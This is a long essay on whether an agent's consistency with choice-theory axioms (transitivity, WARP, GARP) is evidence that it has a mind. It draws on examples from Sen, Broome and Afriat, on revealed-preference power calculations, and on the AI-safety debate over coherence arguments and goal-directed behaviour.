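# Does behaving consistently with choice-theory axioms show that an agent has a mind?

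## What is being judged, and the axioms used to judge it

Choice theory is the branch of economics and philosophy that describes agents by what they choose. Its best-known results show that if an agent's choices meet a few consistency conditions, called axioms, a theorist can describe the agent as if it gave every option a number and chose the option with the highest one. Economists have applied these results to shoppers and firms, biologists to animals, and computer scientists to language models. An agent that meets the axioms appears to want some things more than others. Whether it wants anything at all is a further question, because a pan balance that always tips toward the heavier object can also meet them.

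When two weights are placed on a pan balance, the pan with the heavier weight sinks, or the pans stay level if the weights are equal. If we count the sinking pan as the balance's choice, the balance always chooses the heavier weight, treats equal weights as ties, and never chooses in a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. A shopper whose choices were this consistent would be a textbook rational consumer, yet nobody thinks the balance wants the heavier weight or believes that it is heavier.

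### Beliefs, desires and preferences

A belief is a state that represents the world as being some way, and it is true or false depending on whether the world is that way. A desire is a state that inclines its owner to bring something about. Someone who wants tea and believes there is tea in the pot will usually reach for the pot. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical paper on language models, similarly divides having a mind into internal representations and dispositions to act. It treats the two together as sufficient for having a mind, but not representations alone.

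Philosophers disagree about what beliefs and desires are. Followers of Jerry Fodor take a belief to be an internal representation with the right causal powers. Dispositionalists take it to be a readiness to act, and perhaps to think, as if something were true. Functionalists define it by its causal role, but disagree about which role. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies these accounts to language agents (language models embedded in a system that lets them plan and act) and concludes that a wide range of them allow such agents to have beliefs and desires. But it grants that psychofunctionalists, who require an internal organisation much like a human's, might deny this.

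Having a mind here means having beliefs and desires. Whether an agent is conscious is a separate question. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Rome is in Italy but experiences nothing, so showing that an agent has beliefs does not show that it feels anything. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also distinguishes the two, treating full consciousness as something moral standing might require in addition to beliefs and desires.

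The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It concerns value rather than fact, belongs to an agent, and compares two items, whereas a desire may concern only one. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, treat preferences as mental attitudes that people have even about things they can't choose, such as the weather. Many economists instead use the word for a pattern in actual or possible choices, and in that usage the balance has preferences by definition. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer attributes to an agent because the agent chose one option when another was available. It is safer to state the axioms for a *ranking*, which a person or a balance might have, so that the choice of word doesn't settle the question.

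### Completeness and transitivity

A ranking is *complete* if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who prefers tea to both coffee and water, but has never decided whether she prefers one of those two or is indifferent between them, has an incomplete ranking. The gap doesn't affect her choice when tea is available.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), completeness holds automatically if preferences merely represent choices and the agent must choose something. If the undecided drinker is offered only coffee and water, she will take one, and the record will then contain a ranking she did not have. The pans of a balance must likewise come to rest somewhere, so satisfying completeness tells us little about the drinker or the balance.

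*Transitivity* requires that an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. The clearest violation is a cycle, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea.

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose the drinker with the cycle is holding tea and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. She pays to exchange the tea for water, pays again to exchange the water for coffee, and pays a third time to get the tea back. She now has the drink she started with and is thirty cents poorer. The argument works only if she keeps paying regardless of how much she has already spent, which critics dispute. It also shows only that cycles are bad for an agent that already wants to keep its money, and it gives no reason to think that something wants anything just because it avoids cycles.

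Transitivity can also fail through ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first unsweetened and each later one containing one more grain of sugar than the last. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the sweetest. A real balance, unlike an ideal one, fails in the same way because friction at the pivot keeps it level when two weights differ very slightly. In a long enough series of slightly increasing weights, each balances the next, but the last is heavy enough to tip the balance against the first.

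### Choice functions and the Weak Axiom

So far the options have come in pairs. A *choice function* covers every menu, or set of available options, and gives the one or more options on it that the agent would choose. Three drinks make seven menus, but only four contain more than one drink and so require a decision. Here are three drinkers' choices. Where two drinks appear, the drinker would take either.

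| Menu | Anna | Boris | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea, coffee | tea | tea | tea |
| coffee, water | coffee | coffee | coffee or water |
| tea, water | tea | tea | tea or water |
| tea, coffee, water | tea | coffee | tea or water |

The *Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (WARP) is a condition on choice functions. It requires that if an agent chooses X from a menu that also offers Y, it never chooses Y without also choosing X from any menu that offers both. Anna satisfies WARP. Boris violates it because he chooses tea when the only alternative is coffee, but chooses coffee instead of tea when water is also offered. Clara's violation is less obvious. She would choose coffee when the only alternative is water, but she would choose water and not coffee from the full menu of tea, coffee and water.

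Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, shows that WARP combines two requirements, and that an agent can fail either while meeting the other. Boris's choices from pairs form a ranking, with tea at the top and water at the bottom, but his choice from the full menu does not match it. Clara never takes a drink that another drink on the menu beats, so her choices fit her pairwise comparisons, but those comparisons are not transitive: she ties coffee with water and water with tea, and puts tea above coffee. Boris would pass a test that offered only pairs. A balance has two pans, so it compares only pairs, but someone could use it to run a knockout tournament among a set of weights, and an ideal balance would satisfy WARP there too.

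For a finite set of options and a choice function covering every menu, WARP holds exactly when some complete and transitive ranking yields the choices. (For purchases under budgets, economists use a related condition, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP.)

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. It says that an agent satisfies WARP if it always takes every option that ranks at least as high as everything else on the menu. If such an agent takes X when Y is available, X ranks at least as high as Y. Now suppose the agent takes Y from another menu that offers both. Then Y ranks at least as high as everything on that menu, so by transitivity X does as well, and the agent also takes X, as WARP requires.

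For the other half, we define the ranking by what the agent takes from pairs, so tea ranks at least as high as coffee if the agent would take tea from that pair. The agent takes something from every pair, so the ranking is complete. It is also transitive. Suppose tea ranks at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as water. If the agent takes water from the menu of all three, WARP requires it to take coffee as well, and if it takes coffee, WARP requires it to take tea as well. It has to take something, so it takes tea. WARP then rules out taking water alone from the pair of tea and water, so tea ranks at least as high as water. A similar use of WARP shows that the agent takes the highest-ranked options from every larger menu.

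### From a ranking to a utility function

A *utility function* assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers and tied options get the same number. A *representation theorem* is a proof that we can describe any agent that meets certain axioms as maximising utility or expected utility. The simplest such theorem covers a finite number of options and can be proved by counting.

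For any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set, let *u(x)* be the number of options that *x* ranks at least as high as, including itself. If Anna ranks tea first, coffee second and water last, tea gets 3, coffee 2 and water 1. If she ties coffee with water, tea still gets 3 and the other two get 2 each. The claim is that *x* ranks at least as high as *y* exactly when *u(x)* is at least as large as *u(y)*.

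Suppose *x* ranks at least as high as *y*. By transitivity, *x* also ranks at least as high as every option ranked at or below *y*. So every option that counts towards *u(y)* also counts towards *u(x)*, and *u(x)* is at least as large as *u(y)*.

Now suppose *x* does not rank at least as high as *y*. By completeness, *y* ranks at least as high as *x*, so by the previous argument everything that counts towards *u(x)* also counts towards *u(y)*. But *y* itself counts towards *u(y)* and not towards *u(x)*, so *u(y)* is strictly larger than *u(x)*, which completes the proof.

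Only the order of the numbers matters. Anna's preferences could be represented equally well by 900, 2 and −17 as by 3, 2 and 1, so the 3 and the 1 don't mean that she likes tea three times as much as water. Weight in grams can serve as a utility function for the ideal balance.

Every complete and transitive ranking of a finite set has a utility function, as the counting proof shows. The current edition of the *Preferences* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is mistaken in stating that some do not. The entry cites lexicographic rankings, in which one feature takes absolute priority and another only breaks ties, but these can lack a utility function only when there are infinitely many options. Osborne and Rubinstein give a finite example, in which a filmgoer wants to sit as far back as possible and then, within a row, as far left as possible. Her cinema has 2,000 seats, and their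 utilities run from 1 to 2,000.

The proof's premises are a finite set, a ranking of that set, and two properties of the ranking. None of them concerns what happens inside the chooser. Anna may have imagined the taste of each drink, or she may be following a doctor's list. A vending machine with a four-row table could also produce her column. In each case the same counting gives the same utilities. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* defines representation by a ranking in terms of choices made *as if* the decision maker were trying to pick the best available option. An as-if description can fit an agent's behavior whether or not anything inside the agent corresponds to it. Osborne and Rubinstein likewise note that a utility function that represents someone's preferences need not be what she derives them from.

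### Sufficient, necessary, or evidence

People who argue from consistency to a mind may be claiming that consistency is sufficient for a mind, necessary for one, or evidence of one. These claims need different support and fail for different reasons.

If consistency were enough to show that something has a mind, everything with complete and transitive choices would have beliefs and desires. The ideal balance is a counterexample. One could exclude it by saying that it does not really choose and that the axioms apply only to agents. *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory* offers some support for this, since it contrasts people with particles, which do not choose and are neither rational nor irrational. But the judge would then have to know that something is an agent, capable of deliberation, before applying the axioms, so the axioms would not be what established that it has a mind. The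 counterexample leaves open whether a much richer pattern of choices would be enough, such as one satisfying the axioms that also yield degrees of belief.

Perfect consistency with the axioms isn't necessary for having a mind, since people constantly violate them. Osborne and Rubinstein report on an online questionnaire with 36 questions, each comparing two of nine holiday packages. Of roughly 1,300 responses, only 15% had no violations of transitivity. Nine packages make 84 sets of three, and the median respondent was intransitive on six of them. If having preferences required perfect transitivity, most of these people would have none, which is absurd. It is more plausible that having preferences requires some degree of consistency. Donald Davidson compared preference with length, arguing that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring length meant. Similarly,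 if an agent's choices showed no order at all, an observer could not identify any preferences in them. The axioms don't specify how much disorder is too much.

The remaining possibility is that consistency is evidence of a mind. It is evidence only if an agent is more likely to be consistent when it has a mind than when it doesn't. The judge therefore has to ask how often mindless things are consistent, as well as how often agents with minds are. The rate for mindless things depends heavily on which ones are being considered.

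Suppose, for illustration, that an agent with a mind would satisfy WARP on the four drinks menus nine times in ten. A device that takes one drink at random from each menu would pass a quarter of the time, because six of the 24 possible patterns of choice satisfy WARP, one for each way of ranking three drinks without ties. If the agent either has a mind or is such a device, a pass multiplies the odds that it has a mind by 3.6. If the alternative is instead a vending machine that follows a fixed ranking and so always passes, a pass multiplies those odds by 0.9, which is slight evidence against a mind.

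A process as simple as the vending machine's is a plausible alternative explanation for consistent choices. Osborne and Rubinstein observe that many of the fully transitive responses to their questionnaire fit a simple principle, such as looking only at the price, and that such principles may be easier to apply consistently than complex ones. Perfect consistency is some reason to rule out chance, but it may also be a sign that the agent is following a very simple rule.

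A judge who holds a record of choices must therefore first decide which choices count as choices of the same thing, because whether the record contains a cycle depends on this. Next the judge tests the axioms and works out how easily a random chooser would have passed. Comparison with worms, slime moulds, rats and people then gives an idea of what else passes. Where the choices involve uncertainty, the judge can try to derive degrees of belief and desire from them, and must then decide what "preference" refers to in the result and whether fitting a rational pattern is all there is to having a mind. Anyone who thinks it is not has to find out what produced the choices, which in the case of the balance was a beam, a pivot and gravity.

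## Deciding what the options are

A guest at a dinner party would like an apple but thinks it rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing if the basket holds only one apple and takes one if it holds two. Let *x* be taking nothing, *y* taking the first apple and *z* taking the second. She chooses *x* from the menu of *x* and *y*, but *y* from the menu of all three. Her choices violate WARP in the same way as Boris's, with taking nothing in place of tea and taking an apple in place of coffee, but few people would call her confused.

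The example comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. The guest is consistent only if taking an apple and taking the last apple are different options, and we can't tell whether they are from her choices alone.

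Jullien's *Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (2013) extends the case. Mike takes an apple when there are two on the plate. When only one is left, he takes it if the host hands it to him, leaves it if nobody offers it, and refuses it if the drunkest guest hands it over, yelling "to hell with good manners". If we list only what Mike can end up with, an apple or nothing, the last three situations have the same menu. Sen calls these end results *culmination outcomes*, and contrasts them with *comprehensive outcomes*, which include how the choice came about. An observer who records only culmination outcomes sees Mike choose differently from the same menu, and will probably judge him inconsistent or indifferent. Recording comprehensive outcomes removes the conflict, because the four situations then count as different.

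A menu can also matter because of what the chooser infers from it. In an example that goes back to Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957, a diner orders chicken when the restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs, which he takes as a sign of a good kitchen. His taste in food is the same in both cases, but the longer menu raises his opinion of the cook. This explanation makes his choices reasonable by crediting him with a desire and a belief, so an observer who is trying to find out whether he has desires or beliefs can't assume it from the start.

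### Splitting an option in two

The philosopher John Broome describes an imaginary traveller called Maurice in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly, whereas choosing Rome over the mountains strikes him as cultured. His preferences therefore form a cycle.

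The cycle disappears if we count staying at home after turning down the mountains and staying at home after turning down Rome as different options. Maurice then has four options, which he ranks from best to worst: home after turning down Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home after turning down the mountains. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, calls this move reindividuation and shows that it works on any cycle. If an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, we can count "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" as two options, and put the first at the top of the ranking and the second at the bottom.

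If we split every option in this way, no record of choices can violate transitivity. Three options form three pairs, which gives six finely described options, each appearing in only one comparison. We can assign 1 to the three that the agent chose and 0 to the three it rejected. No option gets both numbers, because none appears twice, so the agent always chose the option with the higher number. The same method works for larger menus. Under this description, Boris and Clara, who both violated WARP, maximise utility just as Anna does.

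Broome saw the problem and asked, "Where will it all end?" (quoted in Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, 2018). WARP compares choices from different menus, so if the description of each option includes its menu, no option is ever on two menus and WARP has nothing to compare. Sen was wary too, and Jullien quotes his verdict that defining alternatives this way would be "quite hopeless" for judging consistency between menus.

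A clear difference between good and bad reasons for splitting an option would help. Filipović describes an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a higher return. Herb chooses Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. Most of us would excuse Maurice but not Herb. Their choices have the same structure, so whatever excuses Maurice must lie in his reasons, which a record of choices doesn't include.

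### Reading a cycle as a change of mind

An observer who refuses to split options can still explain away a cycle by supposing that the agent's preferences changed. The philosopher Adrian Piper works through an example in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Cyril chooses F over G on the first trial, G over H on the second, and H over F on the third. Perhaps he ranked them F, G, H during the first two trials and had reversed the order by the third, in which case his ranking was transitive at every moment.

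The axioms allow this because they concern preferences at a single time. Donald Davidson remarked that the theory restricts only "a temporal cross-section" of an agent's disposition to choose. An agent that makes one choice at a time never displays a cycle within a cross-section, because a cycle takes more than one choice. Piper concludes that the restrictions are "vacuously inviolable", because an observer can always infer a change of preference instead of a violation. Even the drinker who paid thirty cents to get her own tea back may have changed her mind once, just before the last swap.

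The psychologist Ward Edwards dismissed this as a quibble in 1954. He argued that no experiment on choice can mean anything unless experimenters assume that tastes stay constant during the experiment. Piper replies that this doesn't follow as obviously as Edwards thought. Edwards seems right that experimenters need the assumption, but tastes may still change during an experiment.

Repetition can weaken the excuse, though. Suppose Cyril goes round the same cycle twenty times, making sixty choices. Any two successive choices fit a single ranking, but any three in a row do not, so the observer must suppose at least 29 changes of ranking, each timed to suit the next two choices. It is more plausible that Cyril's choice depends on which pair of options he faces. With people, an experimenter can also ask for all the choices at once, as a list of instructions, and then carry out one of them at random.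 That leaves very little time for a change of mind, but it requires an agent that can fill in a list.

### A utility function for any behaviour

If we keep splitting options by menu, by moment and by everything else that differs between choices, each option eventually becomes a *history*, a complete course of events. Only one history occurs. Call it *h\** and define a utility function by *u(h\*)* = 1 and *u(h)* = 0 for every other history *h*. If the agent had acted differently at any point, another history would have occurred and the utility would have been 0. So whatever the agent did, it maximised *u*.

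Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in 2018 using the example of a robot that only twitches. He was criticising an argument that sufficiently capable AI systems would look like maximisers of expected utility, from which people were inferring that such systems would pursue goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that others had made the same observation before him.

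The construction works even if the robot moves at random. Suppose it twitches left or right ten times, with equal probability each time, and its first twitch is to the left. We assign utility 1 to the sequence it actually produces and 0 to the other 1,023 possible sequences. After the first twitch, the probability that nine more random twitches would complete the sequence was 1 in 512. If the robot had twitched right, the probability would have been zero. Twitching left therefore had the higher expected utility, and the same reasoning applies to every later twitch. The robot maximised expected utility at each step, although nothing in it computed a utility or aimed at anything.

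Knowing what the robot would have done in other circumstances would not help either. Suppose it follows a fixed rule that determines its next movement after any possible series of events, and an observer knows the whole rule. The observer can award one point for every movement that follows the rule and none for any other. The robot then gets the maximum score in every situation it could meet.

One might reply that utility should depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, not on how it got there. Richard Ngo (2019) examines this reply in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. He describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If only the traveller's location and remaining money matter, the trip was a mistake, like the drinker's three paid swaps. If histories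 matter, the traveller may simply enjoy making the round trip.

Ngo finds no theorem that requires utility to depend on states. Requiring it would also exclude some ordinary desires. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years, and the state of the world at any single moment may not contain enough information to determine whether that has happened. Someone who wants to play a song from start to finish would not be satisfied by playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

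States also never repeat exactly. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older, has new memories and may be sunburned, so the last leg did not lead back to the original state. We normally ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, Ngo would count that as incoherent, even though the person now remembers refusing. But no axiom forbids an agent from caring enormously about that difference. Ngo concludes that observed behaviour can be incoherent only relative to the features that humans consider important. He later lost confidence in the two definitions of coherence on which he built the argument, but he still broadly agreed with it.

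The twitching robot example shows that if whole histories count as options, everything maximises some utility function. Because everything does this, it can't be sufficient for having a mind, or even evidence of one.

Under some descriptions, the axioms still rule out choices. Suppose tea counts as the same option whatever else is on the menu. If Anna chooses only tea from tea and coffee, and only coffee from coffee and water, the consistency axioms imply that she will choose tea from tea and water, and from all three drinks. She could choose something else, which would violate the axioms. The robot's utility function can't be used to predict its next twitch, because nobody can write the function down until the twitch has happened.

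In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that every object perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to what the object actually brings about. Fernandez thinks the useful question is when it is a good idea to model something as a maximiser, and argues that when it is, the thing's behaviour will at least seem goal-directed to the modeller. This test excludes the robot, since its utility function is just a list of its twitches, but it may not exclude the pan balance, whose behaviour we can predict very well by supposing that it prefers heavier weights.

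The construction also doesn't show that the robot has no desires, since it applies equally well to Maurice, who presumably has plenty. AI Impacts replies to Shah that coherence still pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour. Even if that is right, it is a claim about how agents develop, and would need support from facts about what shapes them. The existence of *some* fitting utility function still wouldn't be evidence about a particular agent.

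### Limits on splitting

The judge needs a limit on how finely to describe the options, and that limit can't rely on already knowing the agent's mind. Otherwise the judge would be assuming beliefs and desires in order to run the test meant to reveal them.

Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Another version allows any distinction, but requires the agent to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Either version would stop Herb if it is irrational to care whether Volkswagen was the alternative. Broome used this to argue against a view named after David Hume, on which any preference is rational as long as it is consistent with the agent's other preferences. Without a limit on splitting outcomes, that view permits any preferences. But any limit of Broome's kind implies that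 some preferences are irrational in themselves, which a follower of Hume can't accept.

The rule is hard to apply even to people. Suppose Maurice avoids staying at home because he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly watching it right after refusing to climb one. Filipović doubts that we can say whether feeling silly makes this a different outcome without first deciding whether Maurice's preference is rational, and the rule was meant to help us decide that. Mamou and Filipović even disagree about the original case. Mamou takes the rule to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome. Filipović reports that Broome would let Maurice distinguish them if refusing the mountains really is cowardly, since cowardice makes the outcome worse.

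The rule gives no answer when applied to something that may not have a mind. Would it be rational for a pan balance to prefer a red weight to a blue one of the same mass? The question makes sense only if things can be better or worse for the balance, or if it can have reasons. Cowardice requires even more, because a coward has to recognise a danger and shrink from it.

James Dreier, another philosopher, suggested asking the agent about comparisons that it could never face. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and staying at home having turned down Rome, because if mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning down mountaineering. But he can imagine the comparison. If he says he would prefer to stay at home, his ranking is transitive, and if not, it isn't. Filipović objects that Herb could pass this test just as easily. Mamou objects that some reasonable people would fail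 it, such as a woman who prefers skiing to staying at home and Rome to skiing, but gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. A simpler difficulty for the judge is that no choice can reveal a preference between options that never appear on the same menu. The evidence would have to come from the agent's testimony, and we would have to take that testimony as a report of what the agent had imagined.

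Leonard Savage, who developed one of the standard theories of choice under uncertainty, required a description of the world to include everything relevant. Mamou reads this as a general assumption of decision theory that the description must already contain everything that matters to the agent, so it can't be split any further. This prevents after-the-fact excuses, but Herb can say truthfully that the presence of Volkswagen matters to him. Also, to list everything that matters to an agent, a judge would already have to know whether anything does.

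Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, include the agent's concerns in their formal model. An agent's *motivating reasons* are propositions that may affect its preferences between the options they are true of. If someone goes to a café because she craves coffee, one of her motivating reasons is that coffee is available there. A *weighing relation* ranks combinations of reasons. The agent prefers *x* to *y* exactly when this relation ranks the combination of motivating reasons true of *x* above the combination true of *y*.

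It follows that the agent must be indifferent between two options if the same motivating reasons are true of both. If the colour of the cup is not among Anna's motivating reasons, she can't prefer tea in a blue cup to the same tea in a white one. So the theory limits how finely options can be split, but only once we know what the reasons are. Dietrich and List leave open what makes a reason motivating. On the simplest account they mention, a proposition is a motivating reason if the agent, in thinking about the world, distinguishes cases where it is true from cases where it is false. Most of us don't distinguish worlds with an even number of grains of sand from worlds with an odd number, so that difference can't motivate us.

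A judge could, to some extent, discover the motivating reasons from behaviour by changing one feature at a time and seeing which changes affect the choice. But this method would work on the balance too, since changing a weight's mass affects which pan sinks and changing its colour doesn't. If a motivating reason requires only sensitivity to a feature, the balance has motivating reasons. If it has to be something the agent thinks or cares about, applying the theory presupposes a mind. I can see no reading that excludes the balance and still leaves open whether the agent has a mind.

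The experimenter can instead list the options before the test and stick to the list. Tea, for example, counts as the same option on Monday and Tuesday, on the left or right of the tray, and with or without water beside it. The agent can then fail the test, and the experimenter can calculate how likely random choices would be to fail it (the test's power). For a language model, the wording of the prompt largely defines the options.

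Fixing the list still involves assumptions, but weaker ones. The agent must be able to respond differently to tea and coffee, which the experimenter can check by swapping their positions and seeing whether the choice follows the drink. This requires the ability to discriminate, which thermostats and balances also have, but not belief. The experimenter must also assume that the differences the list leaves out don't matter to the agent, and that its preferences don't change during the test. These assumptions are harder to check. Sen's guest would fail a test that listed her options only as "apple" and "nothing", and the experimenter might mistake her manners for inconsistency.

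A failure is therefore weak evidence against a mind, because the agent may be drawing a distinction that the experimenter left out. Filipović goes further and suggests giving up finer descriptions altogether and accepting that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains. Maurice's cycle would then not be irrational. But the judge would need some idea of what an agent was trying to do before deciding which domain it was in.

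Passing is more informative when nobody has adjusted the options to fit the choices. It then shows that the agent's choices depend in a stable way on the listed features. With an unfamiliar agent, the experimenter may have to try several lists to find one that makes the choices look orderly. This is a legitimate way to form a hypothesis, but each new list gives the agent another chance to pass, and a long enough search will find order even in random movements. The experimenter should therefore fix the successful list and test it on choices that were not used in the search.

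## Testing the choices, and checking that the test could have been failed

Once an experimenter has fixed the list of options, an agent can fail the test, and the experimenter can work out how easily. Economists usually run the test on purchases. Given a budget and a set of prices, a shopper buys a *bundle*, meaning some amount of each good. A bundle counts as the same option whatever the prices, so what a shopper buys on one trip can contradict what she buys on another.

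Dora and Emil each go shopping for fruit twice and spend $8 each time. On the first trip (budget A), apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2. On the second (budget B), apples cost $2 and oranges cost $1.

| Purchase | Cost at A's prices | Cost at B's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Dora under A: 2 apples, 3 oranges | $8 | $7 |
| Dora under B: 3 apples, 2 oranges | $7 | $8 |
| Emil under A: 6 apples, 1 orange | $8 | $13 |
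| Emil under B: 1 apple, 6 oranges | $13 | $8 |

### The GARP test and Afriat's theorem

To run the test, we work out, for each purchase, what the shopper's other bundles would have cost at the prices she faced. If another bundle would have cost no more than she spent, she directly revealed a preference for the bundle she bought. If it would have cost less, the preference is strict, because she could have bought the other bundle and had money left over. We then link these comparisons into chains. A shopper who revealed a preference for X over Y and for Y over Z has revealed one for X over Z, even if she could not afford Z when she bought X. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) defines a violation of GARP as a case where some chain leads from X to Y and the shopper also directly and strictly revealed a preference for Y over X.

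Dora violates GARP. Under A she could have bought her later bundle for $7, and under B her earlier one for $7, so she strictly preferred each to the other. Emil passes, but only because he couldn't afford either bundle when he bought the other, so his two purchases can't be compared.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that passing this test is all that utility maximisation requires. As *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) states the theorem, a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if a well-behaved utility function fits it. A well-behaved function must, among other things, rank more fruit above less. This condition is needed because a function that gave every bundle the same number would fit any purchases, including Dora's.

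No such function fits Dora. Under budget A, she could have bought her second bundle and spent the remaining dollar on another apple, so if she was maximising, her first bundle must have had a higher utility than her second. But the same argument applied to budget B implies that her second bundle had the higher utility.

The other half of the theorem says that a fitting function exists whenever GARP holds, and Afriat's method also constructs one. Write *p<sub>t</sub>* for the prices on trip *t*, *x<sub>t</sub>* for the bundle bought, and *p<sub>t</sub>·x* for the cost of any bundle *x* at those prices. GARP guarantees that we can find a number *u<sub>t</sub>* and a positive number *λ<sub>t</sub>* for each trip such that, for every pair of trips *s* and *t*,

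*u<sub>s</sub>* ≤ *u<sub>t</sub>* + *λ<sub>t</sub>*(*p<sub>t</sub>·x<sub>s</sub>* − *p<sub>t</sub>·x<sub>t</sub>*).

The utility of any bundle *x* is then the smallest value, across all the trips, of *u<sub>t</sub>* + *λ<sub>t</sub>*(*p<sub>t</sub>·x* − *p<sub>t</sub>·x<sub>t</sub>*).

For Emil we can set both *u*'s to 0 and both *λ*'s to 1, because each of his bundles would have cost $5 more than he had to spend at the other trip's prices, and 0 is less than 5. The utility of *a* apples and *o* oranges is then the smaller of *a* + 2*o* − 8 and 2*a* + *o* − 8. No bundle he could afford under A makes the first expression greater than 0, and none he could afford under B makes the second greater than 0. Both of his bundles have a utility of 0, so he maximised this function on both trips. Many other bundles on his budget lines also have a utility of 0, so the function doesn't predict which one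 he would buy.

### Measuring a failure

Even one small violation is enough to fail GARP. *Afriat's efficiency index* measures how serious a failure is. To calculate it, we count a bundle as rejected only if it cost no more than some fraction of what the shopper spent, rather than the full amount. The index is the largest fraction at which the violations disappear. Dora's rejected bundles cost $7 when she spent $8, so her index is 7/8, or 0.875. A shopper who satisfies GARP scores 1.

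Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability*, interpret the index as a measure of overspending. Dora paid $8 for a bundle under A. Her purchase under B suggests that she liked another bundle at least as much, and that one would have cost $7 under A, so she wasted an eighth of her money.

A score of 0.875 means little until we know what an agent with no preferences would get. The same is true of scores above 0.95, which some experimenters have treated as close enough to maximisation.

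### How often a random chooser passes

Suppose a device picks a point on each budget line at random, with every point equally likely, and can buy fractions of a fruit. Under A it buys between 0 and 8 apples. The two budget lines cross at 2⅔ apples and 2⅔ oranges, so its bundle is affordable at B's prices only if it contains no more than 2⅔ apples, which has a probability of 1/3. By symmetry, the probability that its bundle under B is affordable at A's prices is also 1/3. The device violates GARP only if both happen, and since the two picks are independent, the probability of a violation is 1/9.

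So the device passes eight times in nine. A perfect maximiser always passes, so a pass multiplies the odds that Emil is a maximiser rather than such a device by 9/8. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be 53% confident that he is a maximiser. The efficiency index hardly helps, because the device scores 1 whenever it passes and about 0.83 on average when it fails, so its overall average is 0.98.

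Different prices would not help much either. If the more expensive fruit cost only 25% more than the cheaper one, nearly 20% of random choosers would fail the test, but their violations would be smaller. With any pair of budgets over two goods, fewer than a quarter of random choosers would fail.

Adding more budgets makes the test harder for the device to pass. Suppose the experimenter uses ten separate pairs like A and B and compares purchases only within each pair. The device's chance of passing all ten is (8/9)<sup>10</sup>, or about 31%, so a pass favours a maximiser by about 3.2 to 1. It takes forty pairs to bring the chance below 1%. Comparing purchases across pairs as well would give the device more opportunities to fail, so these figures understate how demanding the test is. Aizcorbe (1991), in *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests*, uses independent sets of comparisons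 in this way to find a minimum for the test's power.

The standard measure, from Bronars (1987), *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, is the probability that random choices on the budgets actually used would violate GARP. With many budgets this is hard to calculate by hand, so experimenters simulate thousands of random shoppers and count how many violate GARP. Bronars proposed three kinds of random shopper. The first is equally likely to pick any point on the budget line, like the device above. The second randomly picks the share of its money that goes to each good, with equal shares on average. The third picks shares scattered around those that real people chose.

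Andreoni and colleagues applied all three to two experiments. In the first, people divided money between themselves and a partner at different rates of exchange. Evenly random choosers would have failed 75% of the time, compared with 59% for random shares and 44% for shares centred on real behaviour. In the second, people traded off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, and evenly random choosers would have failed 91% of the time. Among real participants, 9% failed in the first experiment and 44% in the second, where the test was harder to pass. Random choosers in the first experiment also averaged 0.88 on Afriat's index, slightly better than Dora, and 41% of them reached the supposedly demanding score of 0.95.

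Even a high power figure can be misleading if the budgets cross far from where the agents choose. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also build artificial shoppers by drawing the choice on each budget at random from those real people made. Suppose one real shopper loves oranges and buys 2 apples and 3 oranges under A, then 1 apple and 6 oranges under B. Another loves apples and buys 6 apples and 1 orange, then 3 apples and 2 oranges. Both are consistent, but a quarter of the artificial shoppers built from their choices would repeat Dora's purchases and fail. If both shoppers had bought mostly the cheaper fruit, as Emil did, no mixture of their choices could have failed. The power against evenly random choice would be 1/9 in both cases.

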